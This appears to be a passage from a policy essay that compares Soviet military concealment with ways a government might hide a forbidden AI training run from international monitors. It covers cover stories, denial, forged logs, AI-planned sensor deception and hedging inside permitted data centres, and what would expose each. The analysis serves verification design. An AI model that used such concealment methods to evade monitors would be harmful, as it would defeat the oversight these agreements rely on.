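AI may also reduce the number of people who have to know about a secret project. Allison and Herzog argue that language models could soon replace some of the skilled staff needed to design and conceal a nuclear weapon. Similarly, if AI systems did more of the research in a secret AI project, fewer people would be able to report it. The Soviet method of secrecy among staff would partly work for hiding AI development, and probably much better for a closed government programme than for a company.

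### Distrusted sources and official denials

If Cuban intelligence really did leak the truth through exiles in Miami, it was relying on the CIA having trouble telling true reports from false ones. The CIA had already received hundreds of false reports about missiles, and for six weeks it had no photographs of western Cuba to check new ones against. Monitors of AI will probably also have to sort through many false reports, since a rumour about a secret project takes almost no effort to write and AI can produce thousands of them.

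The second problem is now less serious, because a monitor can check an anonymous report of a large building against recent images. Images will not help if the report is about what a known building is being used for, and the monitor may dismiss a true report because it came from a crank or a political opponent. Disinformation through distrusted sources can therefore still mislead monitors in some cases. The best protection is to judge a report by its details, as CIA analysts did in 1962 when they noticed how well two refugees' accounts of convoys matched.

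Soviet denials worked in 1962 only until Kennedy had photographs. The denials about Biopreparat lasted much longer, because the West's evidence came from defectors and secret intelligence, which it could not easily show publicly. AI is more like the Biopreparat case, because a government accused of a forbidden training run could reply that the data centre was serving customers, and its accuser might have to expose a spy to prove otherwise.

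The accused government would not need people to believe its denial, as long as they remained uncertain. Daley describes how uncertainty damaged the early 1963 negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation. Opponents of a ban also warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

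Official denial could therefore also mislead monitors of AI development, at least when the evidence is secret or technical. The best answer to denial is evidence that other governments can examine for themselves. At Krasnoyarsk, for example, anyone with a map could see that the radar faced the wrong way.

### Exaggerated strength

Khrushchev could claim to be mass-producing missiles because nobody outside the Soviet Union could count them. AI developers cannot exaggerate their hardware so freely, because outsiders estimate the size of large data centres from satellite images. Anyone can also test a model once it is on sale, but claims about a model that a company or an army keeps to itself are as hard to check as Khrushchev's were.

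Outsiders may also underestimate a developer. The Cipher Brief recalls the alarm in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed that its R1 model could compete with OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that by mid-2022 High-Flyer, the trading firm behind DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the most advanced AI chips, and spent about $180 million on two data centres. These figures show that DeepSeek was backed by much more computing hardware and money than a newcomer would be, but they do not establish what R1 cost.

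False claims of strength need an audience with a reason to believe them. In the 1950s the US Air Force had a reason to believe that the Soviets had many bombers, and today an American company that wants fewer regulations has a similar reason to believe that China is catching up. Exaggeration can also work for AI, but only for models that outsiders cannot test. A government bound by a limit on AI would have less reason to exaggerate, because claiming a capability above the limit would mean admitting a violation.

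| Method | What it relied on in the Soviet case | Does it carry over? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical camouflage | rare flights and forces that could move | no | images of construction, power and chip records |
| Dummy sites | an enemy who attacked without checking | in part, against inventories | unannounced inspection, import records |
| Cover stories | real civilian work that looked the same | yes | inspection, insiders, customer records |
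| Secrecy among staff | control over people's movements and letters | in part, mainly in closed states | whistleblowers, foreign agents, hiring records |
| Distrusted sources | many false reports and no photographs | in part, for claims about use | details that a second source confirms |
| Official denial | evidence that the accuser lacked or could not publish | yes | evidence that others can examine |
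| Exaggerated strength | secrecy about the number of missiles | in part, for unreleased models | tests of the model, purchase records |

### How long would the secret have to last?

Khrushchev needed to keep his R-12 missiles in Cuba secret for less than eight weeks, from the first landing until they were due to be ready. How long a government would need to keep an AI project secret depends on what it hopes to gain from the project.

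If a state wants a single forbidden model and already has a suitable data centre, it needs secrecy only for the training run, perhaps 100 days. That is nearly twice as long as the R-12 missiles needed to stay hidden, but discovery afterwards would be less useful to the other side. Khrushchev could ship his missiles home when Kennedy found them, whereas a trained model is a file, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy. Daley writes that a regime which detects the run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning." He recommends checks that operate during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

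A government might also keep an AI model secret long after secrecy had stopped being essential. The Soviet missiles in Cuba could deter the United States only if Washington knew about them, but a model could help with military research or hacking while its existence stayed secret.

Overtaking a rival would take much longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for joint American and Chinese control of AI chips. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's author contributed some writing to the plan and is openly enthusiastic about it.

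The ten years in that estimate is the time the project would need to beat everyone else, who would have far more chips. The project could break a limit on training much sooner, even with a small share of chips missing. On Epoch AI's count of advanced AI chips, 1.5 per cent is about 300,000. If they were all H100s in one place, they could finish the example run in 48 days.

Suppose monitors have a 2 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in any month. The project would have about a 94 per cent chance of staying secret for 100 days, but only a 9 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and Biopreparat shows that a programme can stay secret for longer than this calculation suggests. Still, a plan that needs a decade of secrecy is much riskier than one that needs three months.

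The fastest way to break an AI agreement might be to use permitted data centres rather than hidden ones. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hide a nuclear programme, states that race openly for a bomb, and states that "hedge" by building everything they legally can and putting off the decision whether to make a bomb. An AI agreement that left large data centres running would make hedging easy. A government could obey the limit for years and need secrecy only from the day it decided to break it.

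### Frequent images and old assumptions

The photo gap of 1962 is unlikely to happen again at a large and suspicious site, because satellites do not need permission to fly over a country and radar satellites can image the ground through cloud.

More pictures do not correct a wrong assumption about what a rival would risk, as French intelligence found over Ukraine in 2022. Photographs helped in Cuba because nobody could plausibly explain an R-12 missile as something else. Pictures of a data centre are much more open to interpretation, so an analyst's existing beliefs will probably influence the conclusion more.

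In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in tractor-trailers and blew up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft (Singer, 2025, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*). Russia could have photographed the trucks every hour without detecting the drones, because the trucks looked like all the others on the road.

AI monitors could make similar mistakes by assuming that a company expanding its data centres is only meeting demand, or that a rival is too far behind to attempt a forbidden training run. They could also assume that the rival must be cheating, and this belief would be just as hard to correct if they treated a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment, much as the US Air Force did in 1960.

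An agreement can also rest on a mistaken assumption. Most proposals limit the computing used in training, but Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing during use, without a new training run. A monitor who finds no large training runs could therefore still miss the advance that the limit was supposed to prevent.

### Does AI favour the monitor or the deceiver?

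Some strategists expect more sensors and automated analysis to make hiding nearly impossible. In 1996, before modern AI, General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. More recently, Rose Gottemoeller, a former arms control negotiator, warned that sensors combined with AI could find mobile missiles and submarines.

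Software might be able to read every shipping record or check every new building in a large country, which a person could not do. Allison and Herzog describe software that searches satellite images, trade data and financial records for signs of secret nuclear programmes. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, argues the opposite in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains his two main reasons. The first is that sensor data may be wrong or planted, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. More data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply that theory, and if the theory is wrong, the software will produce worse answers.

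Geist's second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem requires. Many different battlefield situations could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of them out, but each new reading also has to be reconciled with all the others, and in the worst case the work grows too fast for any computer to handle. A commander trying to find missile launchers would then not get an answer before they moved.

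Lin, who admires the book, notes two limits to this second argument. The worst case may rarely occur, and an approximate answer may be good enough. But the designers would have to understand the problem well enough to make the right simplifying assumptions.

In an earlier article, *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) propose that AI could also plan deception. They describe pairs of programs in which one makes fakes and the other tries to detect them, so that both improve. Such programs can already make realistic pictures of people who do not exist, and they think armies could adapt them to produce false sensor readings of military targets, or readings that make no sense to people or computers. They call an automated planner of such deception a "fog of war machine".

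The hider has an advantage here because he knows his own forces and can test a deception on a model of them. The finder has few genuine examples to learn from, and the hider can mix fakes into those. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to alter how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's software. The report is evidence of what the Chinese army wants to do, but it doesn't show that these methods work.

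Geist's complexity argument only partly applies to AI monitoring. He is mainly concerned with an attacker who must find nearly all of an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines at once. The argument is much weaker for a monitor, who has weeks or months, is looking at buildings that do not move, and may need to find only one violation.

The argument about unreliable data still holds, but it applies more to some kinds of evidence than to others. A developer can use AI to forge activity logs, documents or anonymous tips, since it could handle all of these itself. To deceive somebody else's satellite, it would have to change what is in the satellite's view or interfere with the satellite itself. Monitors should therefore be most suspicious of records supplied by the company they are monitoring, and check them against their own measurements.

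An agreement could also forbid some of these methods. Opinio Juris (2026), an international law blog, treats deception between opposing machines as an extension of ordinary military deception, which is generally lawful in war. In peacetime, however, the ABM Treaty banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, and an AI treaty could similarly ban forged records.

Allison and Herzog take a position between the two sides. They define an index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), in which P is a state's ability to hide a nuclear programme and D is the ability of others to detect it. They start with illustrative values of 20 for P and 50 for D, which give −30, because most specialists think detection is ahead today. They expect P to rise quickly because commercial demand improves the technology, while D rises in steps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme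 in 1991. If they are right, monitors could lose their lead between crises.

Whether successful hiding is dangerous depends on what a state is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks a fog of war machine could help keep the nuclear peace, because neither side could be sure of destroying the other's missiles in a first strike. Hidden AI projects would not reassure rivals in this way. Geist and Blumenthal warn that even sincere efforts to build trust would suffer, because each side would suspect the other of showing it a "high-tech equivalent of a Potemkin village".

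Daley adds that better analysis may lead governments to give monitors less access. Software that can detect a forbidden training run can also be used to infer from harmless records how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A government that fears this kind of spying will hand over less data. The monitor then becomes less certain and asks for more, which makes the government more worried. Daley wants systems that reveal only whether a party is complying and that let the party verify what data they have collected. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he considers it unproven that this would work against a determined state.
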